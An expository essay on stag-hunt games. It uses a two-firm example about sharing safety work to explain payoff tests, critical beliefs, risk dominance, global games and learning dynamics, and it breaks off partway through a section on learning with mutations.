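# Stag hunts when private payoffs differ from collective benefit

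## The stag hunt and how to recognise one from its payoffs

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A stag hunt is a situation in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone does worse than someone who plays safe. No one gains by failing to cooperate when the others do, but cooperation can still fail because each player has to act before knowing what the others will do. Writers have used the game to model rowing a boat, draining a shared meadow, disarmament between states and the founding of a society.

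Cooperation among the players often matters to people outside the game. If two companies share what they know about preventing accidents, their customers and neighbours are safer, but the companies may earn nothing from that. Economists call this an external benefit, meaning a gain that goes to others and is not part of the payoff of whoever produced it. It makes cooperation more valuable to society but no more likely. We therefore predict the players' choices from their own payoffs, but include everyone's when judging whether the result is good.

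### From Rousseau's hunters to a model of trust

The name comes from a passage in the *Discourse on Inequality* by the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. He imagines early humans who occasionally join forces for as long as a need lasts and owe each other nothing afterwards. When they hunt a deer, each man understands that he must keep his post. But if a hare runs within reach, he chases it without scruple, and once he has caught it he cares very little that he made his companions lose their prey. Rousseau attributes this to a lack of foresight, since such people "did not even dream about tomorrow". The hunter leaves because he sees a hare, not because he fears that the others will desert him.

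Later readers introduced the fear. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the neorealist school of international relations, used the hunt in 1959 as one illustration of how conflict can arise from people's situation rather than their nature. Clarkson (2025), in *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism*, defends that reading against the objection that the scene belongs to an immature stage of humanity, and argues that other passages in Rousseau support Waltz better than this one does. The dispute matters little for the game itself, which depends on payoffs that Rousseau never gave.

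In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) ranks the outcomes for each hunter from best to worst: he traps the stag with the others, he chases a rabbit while the others stay at their posts, everyone chases rabbits, and he stays at his post while somebody else runs off. With this ranking, a hunter has no reason to leave if everyone else will stay, but he stays only if he expects them to. He has reason to doubt that they will, because a companion may misunderstand the situation, lose control of himself at the sight of a rabbit, or distrust a third hunter. If he voices this doubt, the others have more reason to think that he will leave.

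The philosopher Brian Skyrms assigns payoffs to the story in *The Stag Hunt* (2001): a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone brings nothing. A hunter who is sure his partner will hunt stag does the same. If he thinks the chance is even or worse, he hunts hare, since a 50% chance of 4 is worth only 2 on average. Skyrms concludes that rational players can still reach the better outcome, but they "need a measure of trust to do so". He finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat. Both do best if both row, and the worst result for either is to row while the other sits idle.

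### The payoffs of two firms

Suppose that two firms have each done work on making their products safe, and that each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to share that work or withhold it. If both share, each gains 10. If both withhold, each gains 6. A firm that shares while the other withholds gets only 1, because it has paid for work that now helps a rival, and the rival gets 8. These numbers are only an illustration, and whether AI companies face anything like them is an empirical question. A payoff matrix sets them out, with firm A's payoff first in each cell:

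| | Firm B shares | Firm B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A shares** | 10, 10 | 1, 8 |
| **Firm A withholds** | 8, 1 | 6, 6 |

The game is symmetric, meaning that both firms face the same four payoffs, customarily labelled R, T, P and S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines R as the reward each player receives when both cooperate, T as the temptation payoff to a player who alone holds back, P as the punishment each receives when both hold back, and S as the "sucker" payoff to a player who alone cooperates. These names fit the prisoner's dilemma better than they fit a stag hunt. Here R=10, T=8, P=6 and S=1.

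In Skyrms's version T and P are equal, because a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. In the two-firm example T is somewhat higher than P, because a firm that withholds can still use what the other gives away. Skyrms allows that a hare hunter may also do a little better when his companion goes after the stag and leaves him the hares. So long as the effect is small, he says, the tension between risk and mutual benefit is the same.

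A firm's best reply is the choice that pays it most, given what the other firm does. If B shares, A gets 10 by sharing and 8 by withholding, so it shares. If B withholds, A gets 1 by sharing and 6 by withholding, so it withholds. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two in which each firm makes a definite choice: both share, where a firm that switches alone loses 2, and both withhold, where a firm that switches alone loses 5. The outcomes in which only one firm shares are not equilibria, since the sharer would gain 5 by withholding and the withholder would gain 2 by sharing.

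Mutual sharing is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. The firms may not reach it, because mutual withholding is also an equilibrium, in which neither firm can do better by changing its choice alone. The same four payoffs also determine the critical belief, the lowest probability of the other firm sharing at which sharing is a best reply. In this example it is well above one half, because a firm loses more by sharing alone than it gains by sharing when the other firm does.

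### Two signs and four games

A game is a stag hunt if R−T and P−S are both positive. R−T is what a firm gains by sharing when the other shares, and P−S is what it gains by withholding when the other withholds. When both are positive, each firm does best by matching the other's choice. In the two-firm example, the differences are 2 and 5, so the game is a stag hunt.

This test appears in several literatures under different names. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, calls T−R "greed" and P−S "fear", and warns that the words refer to differences between payoffs, not to feelings. In these terms, a stag hunt has fear but no greed. Jervis made the same distinction when he wrote that the prisoner's dilemma contains both offensive and defensive incentives to defect.

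Keeping R at 10 and P at 6 and changing only the other two payoffs produces all four games:

| Game | R−T | P−S | Example | Equilibria with definite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | + | + | T=8, S=1 | Both share, or both withhold |
| Prisoner's dilemma | − | + | T=11, S=1 | Both withhold |
| Chicken | − | − | T=11, S=7 | One shares and the other withholds |
| Harmony | + | − | T=8, S=7 | Both share |

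In chicken, which biologists call the hawk-dove or snowdrift game, each firm would prefer that only the other shared, but would rather share alone than have neither share. A lone sharer might get 7 if, for example, an accident at either firm would ruin the market for both. In harmony, each firm does better by sharing whatever the other does, so there is no problem to solve.

Raising T from 8 to 11 and keeping the other payoffs the same turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, called the tempting variant here. A firm that expects its rival to share now earns 11 by withholding and 10 by sharing, so it withholds. A firm that expects its rival to withhold still earns 6 by withholding and 1 by sharing, so it withholds too. Both firms end up with 6, although both would prefer the 10 each they would get by sharing. The game changes when T passes R. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality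 Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) varies T between 1 and 5 with R=3, P=1 and S=0, and its stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once T is above 3. Trust doesn't help past that point, because even a firm that is certain its rival will share earns more by withholding (1 more in the tempting variant).

*Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population* (2021) treats the four classes as exhaustive, which holds (ties aside) if R is above P. That condition needs a separate check. If pooling the work were enough of a nuisance to lower R to 5 in the original example, the signs would be those of a prisoner's dilemma, but both firms would prefer withholding, at 6 each, to pooling, at 5 each. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) lists this ordering, T above P above R above S, as a separate game called deadlock. Encouraging cooperation in a deadlock would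 make sense only if it benefited people other than the players.

Some authors define the stag hunt more narrowly, requiring T above P as well. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* justifies such a condition on the grounds that in a social dilemma each player would like the other to cooperate, whatever it does itself. The two-firm example satisfies the narrow definition, but Skyrms's hunters just miss it because T and P are both 3. The definition used here requires only R above T, P above S, and R above P.

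All three depend only on the order of the payoffs. An analyst has to know only that T is below R, not that it is exactly 8, which helps because outsiders rarely know a firm's payoffs precisely. But if R and T are close, a modest error about either can lead the analyst to identify the wrong game. Payoffs may also differ between firms, so the test has to be run for each. One firm with T above R is enough to stop mutual sharing from being an equilibrium. If T is 8 for one firm and 11 for the other, the second firm withholds whatever the first does, so the first firm's best reply is to withhold too.

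### Private, joint and public totals

Now add the public. Each firm that shares its safety work also gives people outside the two firms a benefit worth 4, for which nobody pays it. "Best" can then refer to one firm's payoff, to the two firms' total, or to the total with the public included:

| Outcome | Firm A | Firm B | Two firms' total | Total with the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 10 | 10 | 20 | 28 |
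| Only A shares | 1 | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| Only B shares | 8 | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| Both withhold | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Mutual sharing ranks first in every column, but the lowest-ranked outcome differs between columns. For the two firms together, one firm sharing alone is worse than neither sharing (9 against 12), because the sharer loses 5 and its rival gains only 2. When the public is included, one firm sharing alone is better than neither sharing (13 against 12), because the public's gain of 4 exceeds the firms' joint loss of 3. Somebody acting for society as a whole would therefore want firm A to share even knowing that firm B will not, although firm A would lose 5 by doing so.

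The gap between what firm A gains and what everyone gains is even wider when firm B is already sharing. In that case, A's joining raises the overall total from 13 to 28. Of the extra 15, A receives 2, B receives 9 and the public receives 4. A still gains by sharing, but its gain is a small fraction of the total, and a small increase in its payoff from not sharing would be enough to reverse its incentive.

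The tempting variant does reverse it. With T at 11, mutual sharing is still worth 20 to the firms and 28 overall, and mutual withholding is still worth 12 on both counts. Only the totals for one firm sharing alone change, rising to 12 for the firms and 16 overall. A regulator who looked only at the overall value of mutual sharing would see 28 in both games, even though the firms can reach it by trusting each other in only one of them.

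The sign test requires only the order of each firm's preferences, but adding payoffs together requires measuring the gains in a common unit, such as money. Whoever adds them must also decide that a unit to the public counts the same as a unit to a firm.

### Two common mistakes

A failure to cooperate does not by itself prove that a game is a prisoner's dilemma, though people tend to call any such failure one. *Social dilemma for 30 years*, a 2024 review, reports that researchers frequently use the prisoner's dilemma to simulate environmental protection, the overuse of common resources and price wars. Some of these cases may well be prisoner's dilemmas. But mutual withholding is an equilibrium whether T is 8 or 11, so an observer who finds both firms withholding cannot tell which game they are in. To tell, the observer would need to know what a firm would do if it were sure that the other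 would share.

Jervis himself seems to mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma when he discusses white Rhodesians deciding whether to leave the country. He describes them as being in a many-person prisoner's dilemma, yet he assumes that all of them would stay if most of the others did. That assumption puts R above T, which makes the situation a stag hunt. He also discusses a proposal to guarantee those who left a fair price for their property. The guarantee suits a stag hunt because it raises S, the payoff of someone who stays too long, and so removes a reason to leave early. Skyrms adds that repeated dealings can turn what looks like a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, once the players count how their current choices affect their future partners.

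The other mistake is to include social benefits in a firm's own payoffs. In the tempting variant, suppose an analyst thinks sharing is worth 4 more than the firm's accounts show, and so raises R from 10 to 14 and S from 1 to 5. R−T then rises from −1 to 3, P−S falls from 5 to 1, and a prisoner's dilemma looks like an easy stag hunt, but the firm still withholds because it earns 11 by withholding and 10 by sharing when the other firm shares.

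Payoffs can include concern for others, so this does not assume that players are selfish. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the prisoners' story, the payoffs follow from the stipulation that both prisoners care much more about their own freedom than about their accomplice's welfare. Prisoners who cared about each other would have different payoffs and might be playing a different game. Likewise, a firm's payoffs should include whatever motivates it, including owners who value public safety for its own sake or customers who pay more for it. A sharing firm's payoffs here are 10 and 1, but they would be 14 and 5 if a government paid each sharing firm 4, or if the firms' owners cared that much about safety.

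## Calculating how confident a player must be to cooperate

In the two-firm example, a firm does better by sharing only if it thinks the probability that the other will share is above 5/7, or about 71%. This threshold would be much lower if each firm counted its rival's gains as its own, and there would be no threshold if each firm also counted the public's gains.

### The critical belief

Let p be the probability, in firm A's judgement, that firm B will share. If A shares, it gets 10 with probability p and 1 otherwise. If A withholds, it gets 8 with probability p and 6 otherwise. Its average payoffs are:

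- from sharing: 10p + 1(1−p) = 1 + 9p
- from withholding: 8p + 6(1−p) = 6 + 2p

Sharing is at least as good as withholding when 1 + 9p ≥ 6 + 2p, which simplifies to p ≥ 5/7. At exactly 5/7, both choices are worth about 7.4. If A puts the chance that B will share at 90%, sharing is worth 9.1 and withholding 7.8. If A puts it at 60%, sharing is worth 6.4 and withholding 7.2, so A withholds even though it thinks B will probably share.

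With letters in place of numbers, A shares when p(R−T) ≥ (1−p)(P−S). The left side is what A gains by sharing if B shares, multiplied by the chance that B does. The right side is what A loses by sharing if B withholds, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for p gives the critical belief:

p = (P−S) / [(R−T) + (P−S)] = 5 / (2+5) = 5/7

The same condition is easier to remember as odds. By cooperating, A gains 2 if B shares and loses 5 if B withholds, so B must be at least two and a half times as likely to share as to withhold.

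The basin of attraction of cooperation is one minus the critical belief, here 2/7. It is the largest chance of B withholding that A can tolerate and still share. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) gives two games that show how much the critical belief can vary. In both, R is 1, T is −1 and P is 0. In one, S is −1 and the critical belief is 1/3, while in the other, S is −100 and the critical belief is 100/102, about 98%. Both games have the same two equilibria with definite choices, and mutual cooperation is the better one in each, but in the second game a 3% chance that the other player won't cooperate is enough to make cooperating a mistake.

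Shin, Rob and Morris (1995) introduced a more general term for this idea, p-dominance, in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's part in it is a best reply whenever that player assigns probability at least p to the others playing their parts. In the two-firm example, mutual sharing is 5/7-dominant and mutual withholding is 2/7-dominant.

The critical belief of 5/7 is also the probability that each firm shares in a third equilibrium, where both firms choose at random and each leaves the other indifferent between sharing and not sharing. This probability is a poor forecast of how often firms will share, because it falls when sharing becomes safer. If S rose from 1 to 4, for example, both the critical belief and the probability of sharing in this equilibrium would fall to 1/2.

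In the tempting variant, where T is 11, the formula gives 5/4, which is higher than any probability can be.

### Risk dominance and the even guess

If A doesn't know what B will do and treats B's two choices as equally likely, sharing is worth 5.5 on average and withholding 7, so A withholds. In 1988, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance, a criterion for choosing between equilibria under this kind of uncertainty. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the best reply to a 50:50 guess. Here it is mutual withholding, although mutual sharing is payoff-dominant.

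Sharing passes the 50:50 test exactly when the critical belief is below one half. The test requires R+S to be greater than T+P, which rearranges to R−T being greater than P−S, and that is also the condition for a critical belief below one half. In the two-firm example, R+S is 11 and T+P is 14, so sharing fails the test.

When the firms have different payoffs, a 50:50 guess about the other's choice may lead one firm to share and the other to withhold. Harsanyi and Selten's criterion then compares the equilibria by multiplying together what each firm would lose by switching alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the two-firm example, the product is 2×2=4 at mutual sharing and 5×5=25 at mutual withholding, so mutual withholding is risk-dominant.

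Changing firm B's payoffs shows why multiplying makes sense. Suppose B still gets 10 if both share and 6 if both withhold, but it can't use A's work unless it shares too, so its T is 0, and it loses little by sharing alone, so its S is 5. B's critical belief is then 1/11, while A's is still 5/7. If each firm knows the other's payoffs but not its confidence, it might treat every level of confidence from 0 to 1 as equally likely. B shares at any confidence above 1/11, so A expects it to share with probability 10/11, which is more than the 5/7 A needs. A shares at any confidence above 5/7, so B expects it to share with probability 2/7, which is more than the 1/11 B needs. Both firms therefore share, and the products also favor mutual sharing, with 2×10=20 against 5×1=5 for mutual withholding. In general, mutual sharing is risk-dominant exactly when the two critical beliefs add up to less than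 1.

Harsanyi and Selten did not at first use risk dominance to decide stag hunts. Their theory held that rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium where one exists, a principle Harsanyi dropped in 1995, as *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* recounts. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) gave one reason to take the risk-dominant outcome seriously. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, they proved that players who observe the payoffs with a vanishingly small error must reach it. But risk dominance only shows whether the critical belief is above or below one half. The critical belief itself is more informative because it distinguishes a game at 0.51 from one at 0.98.

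### How far private caution falls short of the common interest

The calculation for A can be repeated with a different payoff. Suppose A wanted to maximise the two firms' total and still had to guess what B would do. The totals are 20 if both share, 9 if one does and 12 if neither does. Sharing is then worth 20p + 9(1−p) and withholding 9p + 12(1−p), so A should share when 14p ≥ 3, that is, at any probability from 3/14 (about 21%) upwards. Adding the benefit of 4 that each sharing firm gives the public removes the condition altogether:

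| A maximises | Gain from A sharing if B shares | Gain from A sharing if B withholds | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 2 | −5 | 5/7 |
| The two firms' total | 11 | −3 | 3/14 |
| The total with the public | 15 | 1 | None: sharing is better at any belief |

The rows differ by the effects of A's choice on other people. If A thinks there is a one-half chance that B will share, A expects to lose 1.5 by sharing, while B gains an average of 5.5 (the mean of 9 and 2) and the public gains 4. If A declines to share out of self-interest, the combined payoff is therefore 8 lower on average.

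If A puts the probability that the other firm will share between 3/14 and 5/7, A withholds, which lowers the firms' expected total payoff. Below 3/14, withholding raises that total but still hurts the public. A planner who could direct both firms would have both share and would not need to estimate this probability. The thresholds matter when someone can influence one firm but has to guess what the other will do.

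Partial concern for the rival can be enough to support sharing. If A valued each unit of B's payoff at a fraction a of its own, its critical belief would be (5−2a)/(7+7a), which falls to one half when a is 3/11. Mutual sharing would therefore become risk-dominant if each firm valued the other's gains at a little over a quarter of its own, perhaps because each owned stock in the other.

In the tempting variant, the gap is as wide as it can be. However confident A is that the other firm will share, the firms' total payoff justifies sharing but A's own payoff does not.

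### Payoffs that cannot change the choice

When A compares sharing with withholding, anything A would receive from B's action regardless of what A does is included in both payoffs, so it cancels out.

Suppose each firm gains an extra 5 whenever its rival withholds, perhaps because a rival that keeps its work to itself looks worse to customers. P rises from 6 to 11 and S from 1 to 6. The difference P−S is still 5, so the critical belief is still 5/7. But mutual withholding now pays each firm 11 and mutual sharing only 10, so the game has stopped being a stag hunt. A firm that looked only at its own best reply would see no change. (The critical belief for the firms' total does change, from 3/14 to 4/7.)

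The same rule holds in evolutionary game theory. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, study large populations in which more successful strategies spread. In a stag hunt, cooperation spreads once the share of cooperators passes a threshold given by the critical-belief formula. The extra 5 adds a constant to a column of the payoff matrix, which doesn't change the threshold. They warn that this result generally fails in other settings, for instance when individuals also play against the people they compete with.

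Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, turned the observation into a way of splitting any finite game. The non-strategic component of a player's payoff depends only on what the others do. To find it in a two-by-two game, fix the other player's choice and average over one's own two choices. When B shares, A's average is (10+8)/2=9. When B withholds, it is (1+6)/2=3.5. Whatever remains is strategic:

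| Outcome for firm A | Payoff | Non-strategic part | Strategic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share (R) | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| Only B shares (T) | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Only A shares (S) | 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Both withhold (P) | 6 | 3.5 | +2.5 |

The last column contains everything a firm needs to work out its best reply, and it gives the same threshold, 5/(2+5). By that column alone, mutual withholding would be the better equilibrium, at 2.5 against 1. Mutual sharing is better in the actual game only because a firm is 5.5 better off on average when its rival shares (9 against 3.5), and that advantage is wholly non-strategic.

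Candogan and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any game, they can change only the non-strategic part so that the pure-strategy equilibria are exactly the outcomes where no player can gain without another losing. In the two-firm example, adding 4 to P and S is enough. Both equilibria then pay each firm 10, but the firms still need 5/7 confidence to share. The critical belief therefore doesn't show how much cooperation is worth.

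Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, describes a finer split by Ryan Kendall, which keeps the strategic part and divides the rest in two. The "kernel" is the average of all four payoffs, here 6.25. The "behavioral" part is the amount the other player's choice adds to or subtracts from that average, here plus 2.75 if B shares and minus 2.75 if B withholds. Adding 5 to P and S raises the kernel to 8.75 and cuts the behavioral part to 0.25. A purely self-interested player who calculates best replies should ignore both numbers. Experiments can test whether people do. Silva cites two games with equal critical beliefs in which 64% and 81% of first-round choices were cooperative.

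A government might promise A a payment of 5 whenever B withholds, to protect A against an uncooperative rival. If A receives the money whether or not it shares, P and S both rise by 5, so P−S stays the same and A is no more willing to share. If A receives the money only when it shares, S rises from 1 to 6, P−S falls to zero, and A has no reason to withhold, however unlikely it thinks B is to share.

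### More than two firms

*Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines the stag hunt for any number of players. Each player chooses between a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky one whose payoff rises with the number of players who take it. For example, five firms might each choose whether to share or withhold. Withholding pays 6. Sharing pays 10 if at least m of the five firms share, including the firm itself, and 1 if fewer do.

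A firm's choice now depends on the probability q that enough others will share. Withholding gives 6 whether or not the others share, so sharing is at least as good when 10q + 1(1−q) ≥ 6, which means q ≥ 5/9, or about 56%. This is lower than 5/7 because T, the payoff from withholding when the others share, has fallen from 8 to 6. The required q is the same for every m, but m affects how confident a firm must be in each other firm for q to reach 5/9.

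If a firm thinks that each of the other four will share independently with the same probability, it can calculate q from the binomial distribution. But firms in one industry read the same news and watch the same regulator, so their choices may well be correlated. A firm can instead use the uniform guess, which treats 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 other sharers as equally likely. It arrives at this guess if it thinks the others each share with the same probability, but considers every value of that probability from 0 to 1 equally likely.

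| Sharers needed (m) | Probability of sharing each other firm must have, if independent | Chance of success if each has an independent 50% chance | Chance of success on the uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

A firm with either guess shares when three sharers are enough and withholds when four are needed, since 0.6 is above 5/9 and 0.4 is below it. The two guesses differ most, in proportion, when all five firms must share. A firm that assumes independence then puts the chance of success at 6%, while one that expects the firms to move together puts it at 20%.

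The gap between private and joint interest grows with the group, because one firm's decision to share can raise the payoffs of several others. With m=4 and a uniform guess about how many others will share, a firm expects to lose 1.4 by sharing. But if exactly three others share, its decision to join them raises each of their payoffs from 1 to 10. Counting those gains, its sharing raises the five firms' expected total payoff by 4.

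So far, a firm that withholds gains nothing from the others' success. Suppose instead that it gets 8, rather than 6, whenever at least m others share. Compared with withholding, a firm that shares then gains 4 if its participation brings the number up to m, gains 2 if at least m others share anyway, and loses 5 if too few share. With m=3 and the uniform guess, these outcomes have probabilities 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, so sharing loses 0.4 on average, and a firm that would have shared under the earlier payoffs now withholds.

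If the free-rider's payoff rises to 11, as in the tempting variant, all five firms sharing is no longer an equilibrium with m=3, since any one firm could leave and get 11. It is an equilibrium for exactly three firms to share while two ride free, and also for no firm to share. There is no longer a single critical belief either. If a firm treats the others' choices as independent, it shares only if it puts each other firm's chance of sharing between about 0.59 and 0.69. Below that range the risk of failure is too high, and above it the firm expects the others to succeed without it. Requiring all five to share removes the temptation to ride free, because no firm can leave without ending the project, but it also requires the most trust.

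With two players, the only uncertainty is the probability p, so the strategy with the bigger basin of attraction is always risk dominant. With three or more players, it also matters whether the others' choices are linked, and the two measures treat this differently. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* (Bukowski and Miękisz, 2018) gives a three-player game in which the strategy with the bigger basin is not risk dominant. A player who cooperates gets 4 if all three cooperate and 0 otherwise. A player who holds back gets 3 if both others hold back, 1 if only one of them does, and 0 if neither does.

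If each of the other two cooperates with an independent chance of one half, cooperating is worth 1 and holding back 1.25, so cooperation has the smaller basin. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure starts instead with a player who expects the other two to act as a bloc. This player cooperates if the bloc's chance of cooperating is at least 3/7, which has probability 4/7 if all chances from 0 to 1 are equally likely. A player who then expects each of the others to cooperate independently with probability 4/7 gets 64/49 by cooperating and 51/49 by holding back, so cooperation is risk-dominant under this procedure. Under the uniform guess, the two choices tie at 4/3. An analyst who finds that "cooperation is the safer choice" in a game with many players should therefore state which kind of guess about the others that finding assumes.

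### Errors in the calculation

The formula uses average payoffs, but a risk-averse firm does not value payoffs by their average. If a firm values each payoff at its square root, a standard way to represent risk aversion, the critical belief rises from 0.71 to 0.81, because the loss from 6 to 1 now matters more relative to the gain from 8 to 10. Adding the same amount of money to P and S also no longer cancels out. Adding 5 to both lowers this firm's critical belief to 0.72, since a firm that earns more when its rival withholds can more easily bear the loss from sharing alone. Dal Bó and colleagues note that risk aversion shrinks the basin in theory, though they found no effect of risk attitudes on behaviour in their experiments.

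In the two-firm example, a small error in R−T changes the critical belief two and a half times as much as an equal error in P−S. If T is really 9, the critical belief rises from 0.71 to 0.83, but if S is really 0, it rises only to 0.75. An analyst with limited time should therefore first find out what a firm would get by withholding from a partner that shares.

A firm may be just as unsure of its rival's payoffs. Suppose A thinks B may secretly be in the tempting variant, where T is 11 and B is certain to withhold. If A puts the chance of this above 2/7, it cannot be 5/7 confident that B will share, even if it would fully trust B with ordinary payoffs. Similarly, if each firm dislikes a one-unit gain by its rival more than a loss of 2/9 of a unit to itself, both are in a prisoner's dilemma even though their financial payoffs form a stag hunt.

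Averaging the payoffs of unequal firms also gives a misleading critical belief. In the earlier case where B gains 10 by matching a partner that shares and loses only 1 by sharing alone, the two firms' average gain is 6 and their average loss is 3, which gives a critical belief of 1/3. But A still withholds if its confidence that B will share is below 5/7. B needs a confidence of only 1/11, yet it also does better to withhold once it is sure that A will.

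## Why play may settle on the safer choice

The critical belief of 5/7 does not determine what a firm in the two-firm example will believe about its rival. Economists have two main arguments that play will end at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which here is mutual withholding. One starts from small private doubts about the payoffs, the other from populations that learn by experience and occasionally make mistakes. Each argument yields a single prediction for a game with two equilibria, but only under assumptions that do not hold in many real cases.

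### Small private doubts about the payoffs

Suppose that sharing brings a firm an extra amount θ, positive or negative, on top of its usual payoff of 10 or 1. This amount might represent customer goodwill or legal costs. Neither firm knows θ. Each has only its own estimate, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Economists call this a global game because the players have to consider a range of games they might be in. Van Damme and Carlsson introduced the idea, and Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000) works through an investment example that becomes the two-firm example once its payoffs are rescaled.

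If θ is above 5, a firm does better by sharing, whatever its rival does, because even sharing alone pays more than 6. If θ is below −2, it does better by withholding, whatever its rival does, because even mutual sharing pays less than 8. Between −2 and 5, the game is a stag hunt. The original example has θ=0, so firms that knew the payoffs exactly could end up at either equilibrium.

When firms have only estimates of θ, its extreme values affect play even if the true value is far from them. A firm that estimates θ at less than −2 withholds. A firm that estimates it at −2 thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, and a rival with a lower estimate withholds. Even if the rival shares in every other case, this firm would lose 3.5 on average by sharing, so it withholds too. The same goes for firms with slightly higher estimates, up to −0.72, where the chance that the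 rival's estimate is below −2 has fallen to 18% and sharing breaks even at best.

But each firm can work this out about the other. Once both know that anyone below −0.72 withholds, a firm at −0.72 has more to fear than before, and the boundary moves up again. The same reasoning runs downwards from 5:

| Round | A firm withholds if its estimate is below | A firm shares if its estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
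| 1 | −2 | 5 |
| 2 | −0.72 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 2.13 |
| Limit | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The boundaries meet at 1.5. A firm with that estimate thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so it gives even odds that the rival shares. Sharing and withholding then have the same expected payoff, 7. The 50:50 guess in the definition of risk dominance, which can look arbitrary, is here the belief of a firm at the switching point. A firm with an estimate of −1, by contrast, is 96% sure that its rival will withhold.

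With θ at 0, a firm shares only if its error exceeds 1.5, which has a 7% chance. As the errors shrink, this chance approaches zero, but the switching point stays the same. A payment of 1.5 to each firm that shares would bring the example exactly to the switching point. Both firms prefer mutual sharing to mutual withholding at any θ above −4, and when the public's gains are included, mutual sharing is best at any θ above −8. Neither threshold affects the switching point, which depends only on what a firm gains by changing its own choice.

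The chain of reasoning can be very long. In the table, three rounds are enough to rule out sharing at an estimate of 0. If the errors were a hundred times smaller, it would take roughly 140, and few managers reason that far about a competitor. Morris and Shin answer that a player can make exactly the same choices without this reasoning by estimating θ, treating the other's choices as equally likely and picking the better action. Players then need to do less reasoning for the prediction to hold, but this requires assuming that those who can't follow the full argument will happen to use the one rule of thumb that agrees with it.

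In larger groups, the argument supports the uniform guess about how many others will share. A firm cannot infer from its own estimate how that estimate ranks among the others, so a firm at the switching point has no reason to think one number of higher estimates is more likely than another. The argument therefore predicts the same choices as the uniform guess in the five-firm example.

This result requires that a firm's gain from sharing never falls as more of the others share. The condition fails if free riders get 8 when the project succeeds, since a firm then gains most when its own participation determines whether it does. For large groups, Morris and Shin assume a weaker condition of this kind and some restrictions on the errors, and prove that exactly one equilibrium has a single switching point for everyone. They don't rule out equilibria of other kinds. For games with more players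 and more actions, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove that vanishing errors still leave one outcome if each player's incentive to choose a higher action rises with the others' actions. But which outcome remains may depend on how the errors are distributed, so the payoffs alone may not determine the prediction.

### What public information changes

Suppose a regulator also publishes an estimate of θ. Both firms read it, and each knows that the other has. Let σ be the standard deviation of the private errors and τ that of the error in the public estimate. In the units of the two-firm example, Morris and Shin's condition for a single equilibrium, whatever the public estimate turns out to be, is

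49 × (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ²+τ²)/(σ²+2τ²) ≤ 2π

With σ=1, the condition holds as long as τ is above about 1.47. If the public estimate is more precise than that, there are several equilibria for at least some of its values. If the public estimate of θ is 0 and τ=0.5, for example, there is one equilibrium in which each firm shares whenever its estimate from the public and private evidence combined is above about −2, and another in which it shares only when that estimate is above about 5. Each firm is now fairly sure of what the other thinks about the payoffs, so it can be confident that the other will share or confident that it will withhold, depending on the equilibrium. The elimination therefore no longer determines what firms do in the middle of the range.

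Public information matters even when it leaves only one equilibrium. If the regulator's estimate is 0 and τ is 1.5, just inside the condition, the switching point is about 4.6 rather than 1.5. A firm whose private evidence is much more encouraging than the published figure must assume that its rival probably saw something closer to that figure, and that the rival assumes the same about it. A discouraging report therefore does more damage than its evidence about θ justifies. Cutting the private errors to 0.1 lowers the switching point to about 1.6.

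Better private information strengthens the case for the risk-dominant outcome, and better public information weakens it. The model with only private estimates is therefore a poor fit for firms that learn about their payoffs from the same audits, accident reports and newspapers. Time can also weaken the case. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan's *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change* studies games in which a status quo collapses once enough people attack it. It shows that when people can gather information and act over many periods, there may again be several equilibria under the same assumptions that guarantee a single one in the one-period game.

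### Learning with rare mistakes

The learning argument assumes far less reasoning. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which successful strategies spread, but individuals occasionally change strategy at random. For example, each of many firms might deal with all the others and choose the best reply to what they did in the previous period. A firm shares if more than 5/7 of the others did and withholds if fewer did. Without the random changes, the population soon reaches universal sharing or universal withholding, depending on where it began, and stays there.

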